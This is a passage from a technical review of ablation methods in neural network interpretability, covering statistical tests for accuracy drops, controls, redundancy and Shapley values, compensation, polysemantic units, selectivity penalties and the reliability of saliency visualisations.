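| Units removed | Ski resort, balanced accuracy (chance 50%) | All 365 classes, accuracy (chance 0.27%) |
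|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy understates the damage to the network's recognition of ski resorts. If the network almost never labels another scene as a ski resort, the share of other scenes it correctly rejects is close to 100%. A balanced accuracy of 81.4% then means that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts (2 × 81.4 − 100). By the same calculation, it recognised about 28% after losing four units and about 7% after losing twenty.

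The last row of the table reports the reverse test, which keeps the twenty most important units and removes the rest of the layer. Ski-resort accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, so these twenty units are nearly sufficient for the task as well as necessary. This is stronger evidence than necessity alone, because a unit that keeps the next layer in its normal working range might be necessary for every class without carrying any information about ski resorts. Twenty such units couldn't pick out ski resorts by themselves.

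The same pattern held across the 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top twenty units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points. Removing some of the least important units improved accuracy on ski resorts, as one would expect if units that help identify other classes sometimes push the classifier towards a wrong answer.

Class accuracy is also a risky measure in the reverse test. With 492 of its 512 units removed, a network could well give most photographs the same label, and if that label were "ski resort", its accuracy on ski resorts would be very high. The 77.7% can't be explained this way because it is a balanced accuracy.

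### How many images make a real drop

A trained classifier normally produces the same output for the same image, so the drop in accuracy on a fixed set of images is exact, but it may not recur on other photographs of the class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a drop of 10 percentage points in a class's accuracy means only five fewer images classified correctly.

The right comparison is paired, because both networks see the same photographs. Call an image a loss if its label goes from right to wrong, and a gain if it goes from wrong to right. Images that stay right or stay wrong carry no information about the drop. If the unit had no particular bearing on the class, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. With n changes, of which g are gains and the larger number are losses, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction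 is

p = 2 × Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = 0 to g

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. This is the exact version of McNemar's test. Five losses and no gains give p = 2/32 = 0.0625, which misses the customary threshold of 0.05.

The net drop alone isn't enough to calculate p. On 50 images, ten losses with one gain and fourteen losses with five gains both produce an 18-point drop, but p is 0.012 in the first case and 0.064 in the second. When ablation changes more predictions, larger imbalances between losses and gains are likely to arise by chance. A report should state losses and gains separately.

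#### Searching through a thousand classes

Suppose removing a unit changes four predictions in every ImageNet class, and each change is equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right. All four changes in a class will be from right to wrong with probability 1/16, so about 62 of the 1,000 classes will show an 8-point drop in accuracy, and about as many will show an 8-point gain. Anyone who looks only at the worst-hit classes has 62 to choose from, and a few of them will probably seem to fit the unit's picture.

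The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 classes the threshold becomes 0.00005, and meeting it takes at least 16 losses even with no gains, a drop of 32 points. Testing all 512 units of a layer on all classes makes 512,000 tests and raises the minimum to 25 losses, half of the images in the class, so the correction would miss many real effects.

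A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It accepts that result and all those before it. If 20 of 1,000 classes have p-values of 0.001 or less, all 20 pass, since 20 × 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.001. Eleven losses and no gains give a p-value this low.

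Choosing the classes using other images helps even more. An experimenter can use training images to pick the three classes that a unit seems to affect most, then test only those three on the 50 validation images. The significance threshold is then 0.05 / 3, so seven losses with no gains are enough to pass, a drop of 14 points instead of 32. Training images are suitable for choosing the classes but not for estimating the drop, because the network was fitted to them and its margins on them are likely to be larger.

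#### Whether the bed unit passes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues report that Places has 200 validation images per class, so the 23-point drop for youth hostels is a net loss of 46 images. They presented the bed unit as an example from a layer of 256 units tested on 365 classes, and probably chose it because the effect was striking. A fair test therefore corrects for all 93,440 combinations of unit and class, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0000005. The drop is still significant if no more than about 80 of the 200 images changed between right and wrong, for example if 63 became wrong and 17 became right.

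Bau and colleagues, however, give 100 validation images per class for Places365. If that number is correct, 23 losses with no gains would still pass, with p = 0.00000024, but 24 losses with one gain would not. Correcting only for the 365 classes tested on this one unit would allow up to six gains. In either case, the classes with large drops are places with beds, a pattern that random damage would be unlikely to produce. The p-value does not account for this evidence.

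The finding that more than half of the units lower some class's accuracy by more than 10 points when removed is less secure. On 100 images, ten losses and no gains give p = 0.002, which is not significant after correcting for 365 classes. On 200 images, a 10-point drop is a net loss of 20 images, which would be significant with up to three gains. As a rough check for any number of images, random flips should produce large improvements in class accuracy as often as large drops. Zhou, Sun and colleagues saw only slight improvements, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the drops, though some of those close to 10 points could still be accidental.

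### Controls worth reporting

Comparing a unit with randomly chosen units is only useful if they are otherwise similar. They should come from the same layer, because removing units does much more damage in some layers than in others. These differences between layers also depend on the class. When Meyes and colleagues removed a tenth of the filters from one layer of VGG-19 at a time, accuracy on one ImageNet class fell much more than on the others for two of the layers, and less than on the others for a third.

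The random units should also be about as active on the class as the unit under test. If 300 of a layer's 512 channels are silent on hens, a randomly chosen channel will be silent 59% of the time, and zeroing it can't affect the result for any hen image. Almost any active unit would look important compared with such a control. If three of 200 matched removals do at least as much damage as removing the unit under test, the chance of a result this extreme is (3 + 1) / (200 + 1), or about 0.02. When fewer than 200 matching units exist, the experimenter can compare the unit with all of them.

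Ablating random directions, which are mixtures of units, tests whether the damage is specific to the network's own units. If ablating a random mixture lowered accuracy on the class as much as ablating a single unit, there would be little reason to picture the unit instead of the mixture.

Retraining the network from different random weights shows whether a result holds beyond one set of weights. Unit 115 in one AlexNet doesn't correspond to unit 115 in another, so the comparison has to use a summary, such as the largest drop in bedroom accuracy from removing any single unit. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more digit classifiers and found that the damage usually depended more on which unit they removed for the digits 1 and 4 than for the digit 2, though individual networks often departed from this trend. Amjad and colleagues averaged their results over 35 to 50 networks. When the claim is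 about how networks of a given kind work, the error bars should show variation between networks, which testing one network on more images doesn't measure.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective neurons does more damage in the first epochs than later, so a measurement on a finished network may miss a role the units played earlier in training.

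Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, used several of these controls together. They trained an AlexNet without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph. They used a separate set of pictures to find units that respond preferentially to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and limited the false discovery rate when selecting them. To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier on the network's outputs and counted an answer as correct if the right ImageNet class was among the five with the highest scores.

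Silencing the face units throughout the network lowered accuracy on the ten worst-hit classes by 53.2 points. Prince and colleagues picked the ten classes and measured the drop on different images, so chance in the selection did not inflate the figure. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. ImageNet has no "face" class, and silencing the face units mainly lowered accuracy on dog breeds and on objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles.

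Silencing a group of units reduced accuracy more for classes that normally activated the group more strongly, with an average correlation of −0.57. For random groups with the same number of units in each layer, the correlation was close to zero. The random groups were not matched for activation, so some of this difference may reflect how active the selected units were. But high activity alone would not explain why silencing face units and silencing scene units reduced accuracy on different classes.

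### Transformers and other newer models

Comparable experiments on newer models mostly remove groups of units. *Granular Concept Circuits* reports that accuracy in transformers fell by 33.85 points after removing the groups it had identified for particular concepts, and by 0.81 points after removing the same number of random nodes. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) searches four image transformers for chains of neurons that run through each model's layers, and finds that the chains cluster by image class. It also runs a version of the reverse test, keeping the chain and pruning other neurons. Neither result implies that a single neuron in a transformer can be as important to a class as the bed unit is in AlexNet.

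Accuracy gains in unrelated classes also occur outside image recognition. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removes 26 neurons that an audio model shares between classical music and jazz. The intact model classified both genres perfectly. Removing these neurons affected classification more than removing random ones and improved accuracy on country and pop. The paper suggests that the model had relied too heavily on these neurons, which caused it to misclassify some country and pop recordings.

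*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) uses Topo-Omni, a model that arranges units on a sheet so that those with similar preferences form clusters. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images impaired face recognition. Face recognition did not depend in the same way on the clusters for other categories. Pushing 15% of the face-selective units towards their response to faces made the model detect a face in nearly every image, whatever the image contained.

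## When removal gives the wrong answer about importance

Removing units one at a time can make an important unit look useless, or make two units together look responsible for more than the network's entire output. Two toy networks, each with two units, a and b, show how this happens. On a photograph of a hen, both units output 1, and each network should also output 1.

One network computes max(a, b), so its output is 1 when either unit fires. Removing one unit changes nothing because the other is enough, but removing both reduces the output to 0. The other network computes min(a, b), so both units must fire. Removing either one reduces the output to 0, so the separate effects sum to 2, even though the output can fall by only 1. For comparison, the table also includes a network that averages its two units.

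| Output | Drop without a | Drop without b | Drop without both | Interaction | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| (a + b) / 2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The interaction is the drop from removing both units minus the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. A positive value means the units are redundant, so each can replace the other. A negative value means they depend on each other, and zero means their effects are additive.

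### Averaging over every order of removal

The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average effect of removing a unit over all possible removal orders. In the max network, removing a before b causes no drop, but removing it after b causes a drop of 1, so its average is ½. In the min network, removing a before b causes a drop of 1 and removing it after b causes none, so the average is again ½. The values always sum to the total drop, so this method neither misses redundant units nor counts the same damage twice.

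However, the Shapley value can be the same for networks that behave very differently. Deleting unit a is safe in the max network but not in the min network, yet its Shapley value is ½ in both. Reporting the single drop and the interaction alongside the Shapley value distinguishes the two cases.

Even 20 units can also be removed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, so in practice one samples orders at random. Suppose five units are exact duplicates. Removing one of them matters only if the other four have already been removed, which happens in a fifth of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. With 400 random orders, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.02. For a layer of 512 units and 50 images, 400 orders require about 10 million runs, 400 times as many as removing each unit once.

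In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Ghorbani and Zou reduced this computation in two ways. They stopped following a removal order once the damaged network was nearly useless, because further removals could hardly change the result. They also used a bandit algorithm to direct new samples to the units whose ranking was still uncertain. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the accuracy of the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3.

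That is good evidence that the method finds a set of filters whose removal does damage, but weaker evidence of what each filter does in the intact network. When units are removed in random order, on average half of the others are already gone before a given unit is removed. Most of the samples therefore come from badly damaged networks.

### Redundancy in trained classifiers

In the small digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied, 4 of the 20 units in the first hidden layer had little effect when removed one at a time. The researchers called them top candidates for pruning. They also found that removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the two single removals. So even if each of the four units can be removed alone with little effect, removing all four may do serious damage.

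If two units are redundant, removing both should do more damage than the two separate removals combined, but accuracy can show this pattern even without redundancy. Suppose an image has a margin of 3, to which two units contribute 2 each. Removing either unit leaves a margin of 1 and a correct label, while removing both leaves a margin of −1 and a wrong label. The effects on the margin add up exactly, but the units look redundant because the label changes only when both are removed. It is therefore better to calculate interactions from margins than from accuracy.

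A recent example comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed these models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They kept the cases in which a model answered correctly from general knowledge. They then zeroed attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each pass on information separately, to see whether the answer switched to the colour in the picture.

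In Qwen-VL 7B, zeroing 21 heads together switched 145 of 212 answers (68.4%). For 85.5% of those 145, zeroing any one head alone was not enough. The most influential head switched only 9.4% of answers when zeroed alone, so a search based on single removals would have found little.

The result was different in PaliGemma 3B. Zeroing eight heads together switched 95.9% of answers, and only 35.3% of those could not be switched by zeroing any single head. Zeroing one particular head alone switched 58.7% of answers. Apparent redundancy can therefore vary greatly between models that do the same task.

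Even where the effect was spread over many heads, zeroing a single head lowered the margin of the knowledge-based answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points. These contributions mostly didn't show up in a count of switched answers. As in the two-unit example, some of what looks like redundancy may just be many modest contributions adding up.

Small individual effects can also mislead a critic of single-unit explanations, because redundant units can each look unimportant even when the group is essential. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that *Network Dissection* linked as many as 37 units of a ResNet to "airplane". He points to later ablations in which removing a unit typically reduced a class's performance by around 8%, and infers that removing all 37 would probably do only minor harm to the recognition of aeroplanes. That doesn't follow, because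 the 37 units may be redundant. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed ten greedily chosen units together, the target class lost more than 40 points. Testing Freiesleben's inference would require removing all 37 units together.

Removing neurons in groups can also reverse a conclusion about selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports that Amjad and colleagues agreed with Morcos and colleagues when they removed neurons one at a time, but that their results suggested selectivity was beneficial when they removed neurons cumulatively. Redundancy would explain the difference.

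The warning sign is a set of units that rise and fall together across images but do little damage when removed individually. For a shortlist of 50 units, testing every pair takes 1,225 removals per image, which is feasible. But if three units are duplicates, removing any two changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. It is safer to remove a whole group of correlated units, then put them back one at a time to see which can restore the margin.

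### When later layers respond to the removal

Removing a unit can also change the inputs to later units, and their response can offset part of the damage. Researchers call this compensation or self-repair, although the weights stay the same during an ablation.

Suppose unit a outputs 10 and adds 10 to the margin. A later unit, c, outputs 0.4 × a, which is 4, and subtracts that from the margin. Removing a also ends c's subtraction, so the margin falls by only 6. If the experimenter removes a but holds c at 4, the margin falls by 10. The drop of 6 correctly measures the total effect of removing a, but it understates a's direct contribution.

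Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair works in this way. In their account, the later components already counteract the signal in the intact network, and ablation only stops them from doing so. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict.

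They treat every replacement value as a dose. If a neuron outputs a on one input and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing its output with v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

The formula also works for image classifiers, given matched pairs of images. Suppose a snow unit outputs 10 on a ski slope in winter and 2 on the same slope in summer, and its mean over the dataset is 7. Zeroing it in the winter photograph gives a dose of 2 × 6 / (2 − 10) = −1.5, which goes beyond the summer value. Replacing it with the mean gives +0.25. If the unit outputs 7 in winter and 5 in summer on another slope, zeroing gives a dose of −6, while replacing it with the mean gives +1 and changes nothing. The same ablation method can therefore give very different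 doses on different images.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. They fitted a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dosed neurons. A negative γ marks a counterweight, a component that pushes against the signal. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ to within a median of 9% of each component's range. One neuron in a model called Gemma opposed the verdict by 2.1 points in the intact network but supported it by 3.9 once the researchers had reversed the signal strongly enough.

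This explanation is persuasive for the components Ahmad and colleagues tested, but all of the evidence comes from language models. They also chose components whose output was recognisably related to truth or falsity, and the lines held only between +1 and −1. Zeroing a unit can easily go past −1, as it does with the snow unit.

In an image classifier with ReLU, some units may switch on when another unit is removed. Suppose a backup unit outputs max(5 − a, 0) and adds its output to the margin. It outputs 0 when a is 10 and outputs 5 when a is removed, so the margin falls by only 5.

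Lowering a in steps can distinguish the backup unit from a counterweight. If the later unit is the counterweight c, lowering a from 10 to 5 reduces the margin by 3, and lowering it from 5 to 0 reduces the margin by another 3. If the later unit is the backup, the margin falls by 5 in the first step and then stays level. Plotting the margin at five or six values of a would show a straight line for the counterweight and a bend for the backup unit.

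Normalisation may also compensate for a removal. In a transformer, layer normalisation rescales what remains, though Ahmad and colleagues found that this explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode can't compensate this way because its constants are fixed.

A later unit whose contribution moves in the opposite direction to the damage is the sign of compensation. One can measure the size of the compensation by repeating the ablation while holding that unit at its original value, as with c above. The difference between the two drops is the compensation that passes through the unit.

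### Why a null result doesn't show that a unit is unimportant

A removal may have no visible effect for reasons other than redundancy and compensation. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that removing a component measures a different quantity from copying in its value from another input, even in an idealised network with no compensation.

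The theory assumes that each component adds a term to a score, and that the sign of the score decides between two labels, A and B. If a component has weight w and outputs a_A on input A and a_B on input B, copying its value from the run on A into the run on B changes the score by w(a_A − a_B). Removing it from the run on B changes the score by −w a_B. The effect of copying therefore depends on how much the component's output differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removal depends only on its output on B.

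Suppose three components each contribute −0.5 to the score on input B and +1 on input A, and a constant of 0.5 is added to the total. The score is −1 for B and 3.5 for A, so both labels are right. Copying any one component's value from A into B raises B's score by 1.5, to 0.5, and changes the label. Removing that component raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the label stays the same. Each component therefore looks decisive when tested by copying but dispensable when tested by removal, even though removing all three raises the score to 0.5 and changes the label.

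If the score is the margin between two classes, the assumption of separate terms holds exactly for the last channels of an image classifier that ends with average pooling and one linear layer. But a channel that follows ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its contribution can't change sign between images, for example from −0.5 to +1.

Removal can also miss a unit's importance when the unit is inactive on the test images. If a snow unit is inactive on a photograph of a beach, zeroing it changes nothing, but copying in its value from a photograph of a ski slope might change the label to "ski resort". Researchers should therefore report the unit's activation on the test images alongside any null result. If the unit was inactive on most of them, they can test it on images where it is active, or copy in its value from such an image.

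In earlier layers, the terms aren't separate because later layers recompute their outputs after a removal. Khemais tested how much this matters in small transformers trained on a synthetic task. Over 39 ablation settings, the idealised model predicted the damaged network's behaviour less well when components interacted more (a rank correlation of −0.83). The first 14 settings suggested a clean cut-off between good and bad predictions, but it disappeared in the other 25. These results therefore give no level of interaction below which it is safe to add up single-unit effects.

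### Units that carry several features, and features that span many units

Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must affect the concept's role in the prediction. This is a sensible standard, but a single unit can fail it even if the network represents the concept.

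A polysemantic unit can satisfy the first condition and fail the second. Freiesleben discusses a unit for which images generated to activate it as strongly as possible resemble cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. A simpler example has two units: u outputs 10 for both cats and cars, and v outputs 10 for cats and 0 for cars. The next layer computes the cat score as v and the car score as u − v, so both cats and cars get the right label.

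Removing u leaves the cat score on cat photographs at 10 and lowers the car score to −10, which widens the cat score's lead. On car photographs, both scores become 0, so the network can no longer distinguish the two classes. Although u responds equally strongly to cats and cars, only the recognition of cars depends on it. Removing v, which responds only to cats, makes the network label every cat a car, because nothing now cancels u's contribution to the car score.

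Anyone who looks only at cat photographs would see that the unit is strongly active but that removing it has no effect, and might suspect redundancy. A mismatch between the classes that activate the unit and the classes on which performance drops without it is a sign that the unit is polysemantic. It helps to record the drop for every class that activates the unit, and to note which wrong labels the classifier gives. Ablating the unit still can't remove its response to cars while keeping its response to cats.

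Features spread over many units cause the opposite problem. Suppose a layer represents snow of strength 8 with sixteen units that each output 2, and the next layer recovers the strength by adding the outputs and dividing by 4. Removing one unit lowers the result from 8 to 7.5. That 6% loss would rarely change a label, and removing any one of the other fifteen units instead would have the same effect.

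The solution is to remove a direction, meaning a particular mixture of units. If **a** is the list of the layer's activations and **d** is a direction of length 1, the replacement is

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **d**) **d**

where **a** · **d** multiplies matching entries and adds the products. For the snow feature, every entry of **d** is ¼, so **a** · **d** = 16 × 2 × ¼ = 8. The formula subtracts 8 × ¼ = 2 from each unit and leaves no snow signal. Features in perpendicular directions remain intact, whereas zeroing all sixteen units would remove those too.

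The difficult part is finding the direction. One method, TCAV, trains a linear classifier on the layer's activations to separate images that contain the concept from images that don't, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. Freiesleben warns that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction meant for "basketball" may represent "orange". A linear classifier can also find information that later layers ignore, so one still has to remove the direction and compare the damage with the damage from removing random directions. Sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions without labelled concepts, are another option.

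If the linear classifier easily detects snow but removing any single unit barely changes the ski-resort margin, the snow feature is probably spread across multiple units. Removing the classifier's direction is then a much fairer test of the network's dependence on snow than removing units one at a time.

### What this network uses and what a network needs

To find out whether a network needs a certain kind of unit, researchers either retrain after a removal or change the training itself.

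Meyes and colleagues restored most of a damaged VGG-19's accuracy by retraining it in rounds. In each round, they removed a random quarter of the filters in one layer, froze the layers before it, and trained the rest of the network for at least five passes over the data. The random selection sometimes included filters they had already removed, so six rounds would leave about 18% of the filters (0.75⁶ = 0.178). Because the earlier layers were frozen, the recovery must have come from later layers learning to use the remaining filters.

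A direct test of whether networks need selective units is to discourage them during training. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the usual training loss:

total loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

The mean covers all convolutional layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different starting weights.

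| ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (α = 0) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Mild penalty (α = −1) | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| Stronger penalty (α = −3) | 0.12 | no reliable difference from ordinary training |
| Strong reward (α = 5) | not given | about 25% |

Dividing mean selectivity by about 2.5 in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 didn't affect accuracy, and dividing it by about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest strength tested. These networks didn't need as much class selectivity as ordinary training gave them.

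The networks might have kept the same selectivity but spread it over mixtures of units, where the penalty didn't apply. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear mixtures with the highest selectivity. Even these became less selective as the penalty increased, so the penalty did more than move selectivity from single units to linear mixtures.

The last two convolutional layers were an exception, with about the same maximum under every penalty. Class information may have survived there in mixtures of units even when single units were less selective. Experimenters often ablate units in these layers, so a null result there is a good reason to test directions.

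The timing of the penalty also matters. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive and colleagues followed ResNet-50s through 90 epochs of ImageNet training. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell over the next few, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

They then applied a strong penalty (α = −20) to the early and middle layers only, training five networks for each main condition. Networks penalised from the start ended with significantly lower accuracy, but those whose penalty began at any epoch from 1 to 5 did almost as well as ordinary networks. Networks penalised only for the first few epochs recovered, but took more than 20 further epochs to do so. A penalty of −1 made little difference whenever it began, which is consistent with the ResNet-18 result, where a mild penalty did no harm.

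Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective units in the early and middle layers are remnants of a brief stage when training depended on them. Removing a unit from the finished network could therefore have little effect even if the network needed that unit to learn.

Their ablations of fully trained networks support this. Removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels in random order in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last group of layers.

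## Picturing what a single unit responds to

Researchers use four kinds of picture to find out what an important unit responds to: crops of the photographs that activate it most strongly, enlarged activation maps, heatmaps traced from the unit back to the pixels, and images synthesised to activate it. Average visualisations are also built from crops and heatmaps, so a poor choice at this stage affects the average too.

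### Cropping the strongest responses

Oramas and colleagues cropped photographs to the unit's receptive field at a strong response, which requires converting the response's position in the activation map into a position in the photograph.

In the third convolutional layer of the scene classifier described at the start, neighbouring positions are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 pixels apart, and the first is centred on pixel 17, counting from 0. If the strongest response is at row 6 and column 9 of the map, the crop is centred on row 17 + 6 × 16 = 113 and column 17 + 9 × 16 = 161 of the photograph. The theoretical receptive field is 99 pixels wide, so the crop covers rows 64 to 162 and columns 112 to 210.

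The region with a measurable effect on the unit is only about 52 pixels wide, just over a quarter of the area of the 99-pixel crop. Cropping to 52 pixels leaves out pixels that hardly matter. The 99-pixel crop keeps surroundings that help a viewer recognise the object, but the viewer may wrongly conclude that the unit responds to them. Drawing the 52-pixel square inside the larger crop keeps the surroundings and shows which part affects the unit. Near the border, the field extends beyond the photograph. Filling the missing part with grey keeps the response in the centre of the crop, whereas sliding the crop inwards would misalign it with the others in the average.

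Some researchers rank photographs by the mean of the activation map instead of its maximum. If a 7 × 7 map contains a single 20 and 48 zeros, its maximum is 20 and its mean is 0.41. A map filled with 2s has a maximum and mean of 2. Ranking by the maximum therefore favours small, distinct objects over textures that fill the frame, and ranking by the mean does the reverse. If a unit feeds average pooling, the classifier uses the mean.

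Taking only the strongest crop from each photograph keeps the collection varied, but it would hide a second object that also activates the unit. Taking a crop at every strong position could produce dozens of nearly identical crops of a single snowy slope. A reasonable compromise is to allow two or three non-overlapping crops per photograph.

### What the strongest responses leave out

Suppose a unit responds strongly to snow and more weakly to bright sky, and an experimenter runs it on 50,000 photographs.

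| Content | Photographs | Activation | Share of the unit's total activation | Number in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 150 | 15 to 25, average 20 | 7% | 100 |
| Bright sky | 5,000 | 6 to 10, average 8 | 93% | 0 |
| Anything else | 44,850 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The top 100 crops all show snow, although sky produces most of the unit's activation. If removing the unit reduced accuracy on beaches, these crops would not show why. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) mention the same concern about synthesised images, which may miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation.

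Taking crops from one class at a time would reveal the sky, because the unit's strongest responses among beach photographs would all come from it. Like the average images from Oramas and colleagues, crops from one class need to be compared with random crops from the same class. Crops taken from all classes show whether the unit has a wider role, and they don't need this comparison.

Sampling from the whole range of activations would also work. One way is to rank the 5,150 photographs that activate the unit, divide them into ten equal groups and draw ten crops from each group. This gives about 3 snow crops and 97 sky crops, which reflects how often each occurs. Another way is to divide the activation scale into equal steps and draw 25 crops from each. The step from 5 to 10 contains only sky, the step from 10 to 15 is empty, and the steps from 15 to 25 contain only snow. An empty step between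 two kinds of crop suggests that the unit responds to two features.

### Enlarging the activation map

Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features* that an enlarged activation map shows where the unit responded but not which feature it responded to. Colour, texture and shape can all occupy the same pixels, and the unit may respond to only one of them.

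They separate these features by altering the photograph until the unit's map stays the same but every other unit in the layer is as quiet as possible. Apart from constant factors for the size of the maps and the image, their method minimises

‖F̂ᵢ − Fᵢ‖₂ / ‖Fᵢ‖₂ + α Σ ‖F̂ⱼ‖₁ / Σ ‖Fⱼ‖₁ + β ‖X̂‖₁

where Fᵢ is the unit's map on the original photograph, F̂ᵢ is its map on the altered image X̂, and both sums cover the other units j in the layer. The last term removes leftover noise. For one unit in the first layer of a network, the active regions of the photograph contained several colours, but the altered image suggested that the unit responds only to green.

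The method left much more activity in the other units in the second and third blocks of VGG-16 (mean squared activations of 0.55 and 0.34) than in the last two blocks (0.07). Zhuang and colleagues took this as a sign that units in the middle layers are more closely related. There may be no image that activates only one of them.

### Tracing a response back to the pixels

The methods that run the network backwards from a unit to the pixels differ mainly in what they do at each ReLU. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that ordinary backpropagation uses the forward pass to determine what to block, a deconvolutional network uses the backward signal, and guided backpropagation uses both. Three cases show the difference, where y is the ReLU's input on the forward pass and R is the signal coming back from above.

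| y | R | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5.

Guided backpropagation gives much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient, but the detail may come from the photograph rather than the network. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class score approximately reproduces the input image.

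A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) give positive totals and pass the ReLU, and their sum is (2, 0), which is twice the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters but drops those with negative weights in the next layer. With many random filters, the dropped ones don't favour any direction, so the sum still resembles the patch. The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, which cancel the positive ones and leave noise.

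Trained networks behave similarly. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient picture changed considerably but the guided one hardly did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of several networks with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. The guided pictures stayed the same throughout, whereas those from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, and guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

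LRP has a similar weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of VGG-16 were randomised. The tests have also been criticised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided and plain backpropagation did equally well in a modified version of the test on a variety of custom tasks.

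#### Using the heatmap only to locate the input

The usual defence is that these failures concern explanations of a class, whereas a unit's heatmap only has to show which part of the photograph reached the unit. A backward pass that starts at one position of a convolutional map can mark only pixels in that position's receptive field, so the location can be right even if the fine detail is just the photograph's own edges. The flower test by Oramas and colleagues supports this defence, since guided heatmaps matched the known regions better than enlarged activation maps did.

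An experiment by Nie and colleagues also partly supports it. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the bottom up, leaving the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background, so the pictures do depend on what those layers have learned. Loading the trained fully connected layers made almost no difference.

The defence doesn't work for fully connected neurons. Nie and colleagues argue that, in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, the signals traced back from any two neurons are almost identical, because the neurons' weights have very similar distributions. This is a serious problem for Oramas and colleagues' ImageNet pictures, since most of the units they selected for ImageNet were in fully connected layers. Adebayo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which some backpropagation methods failed to distinguish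 between neurons.

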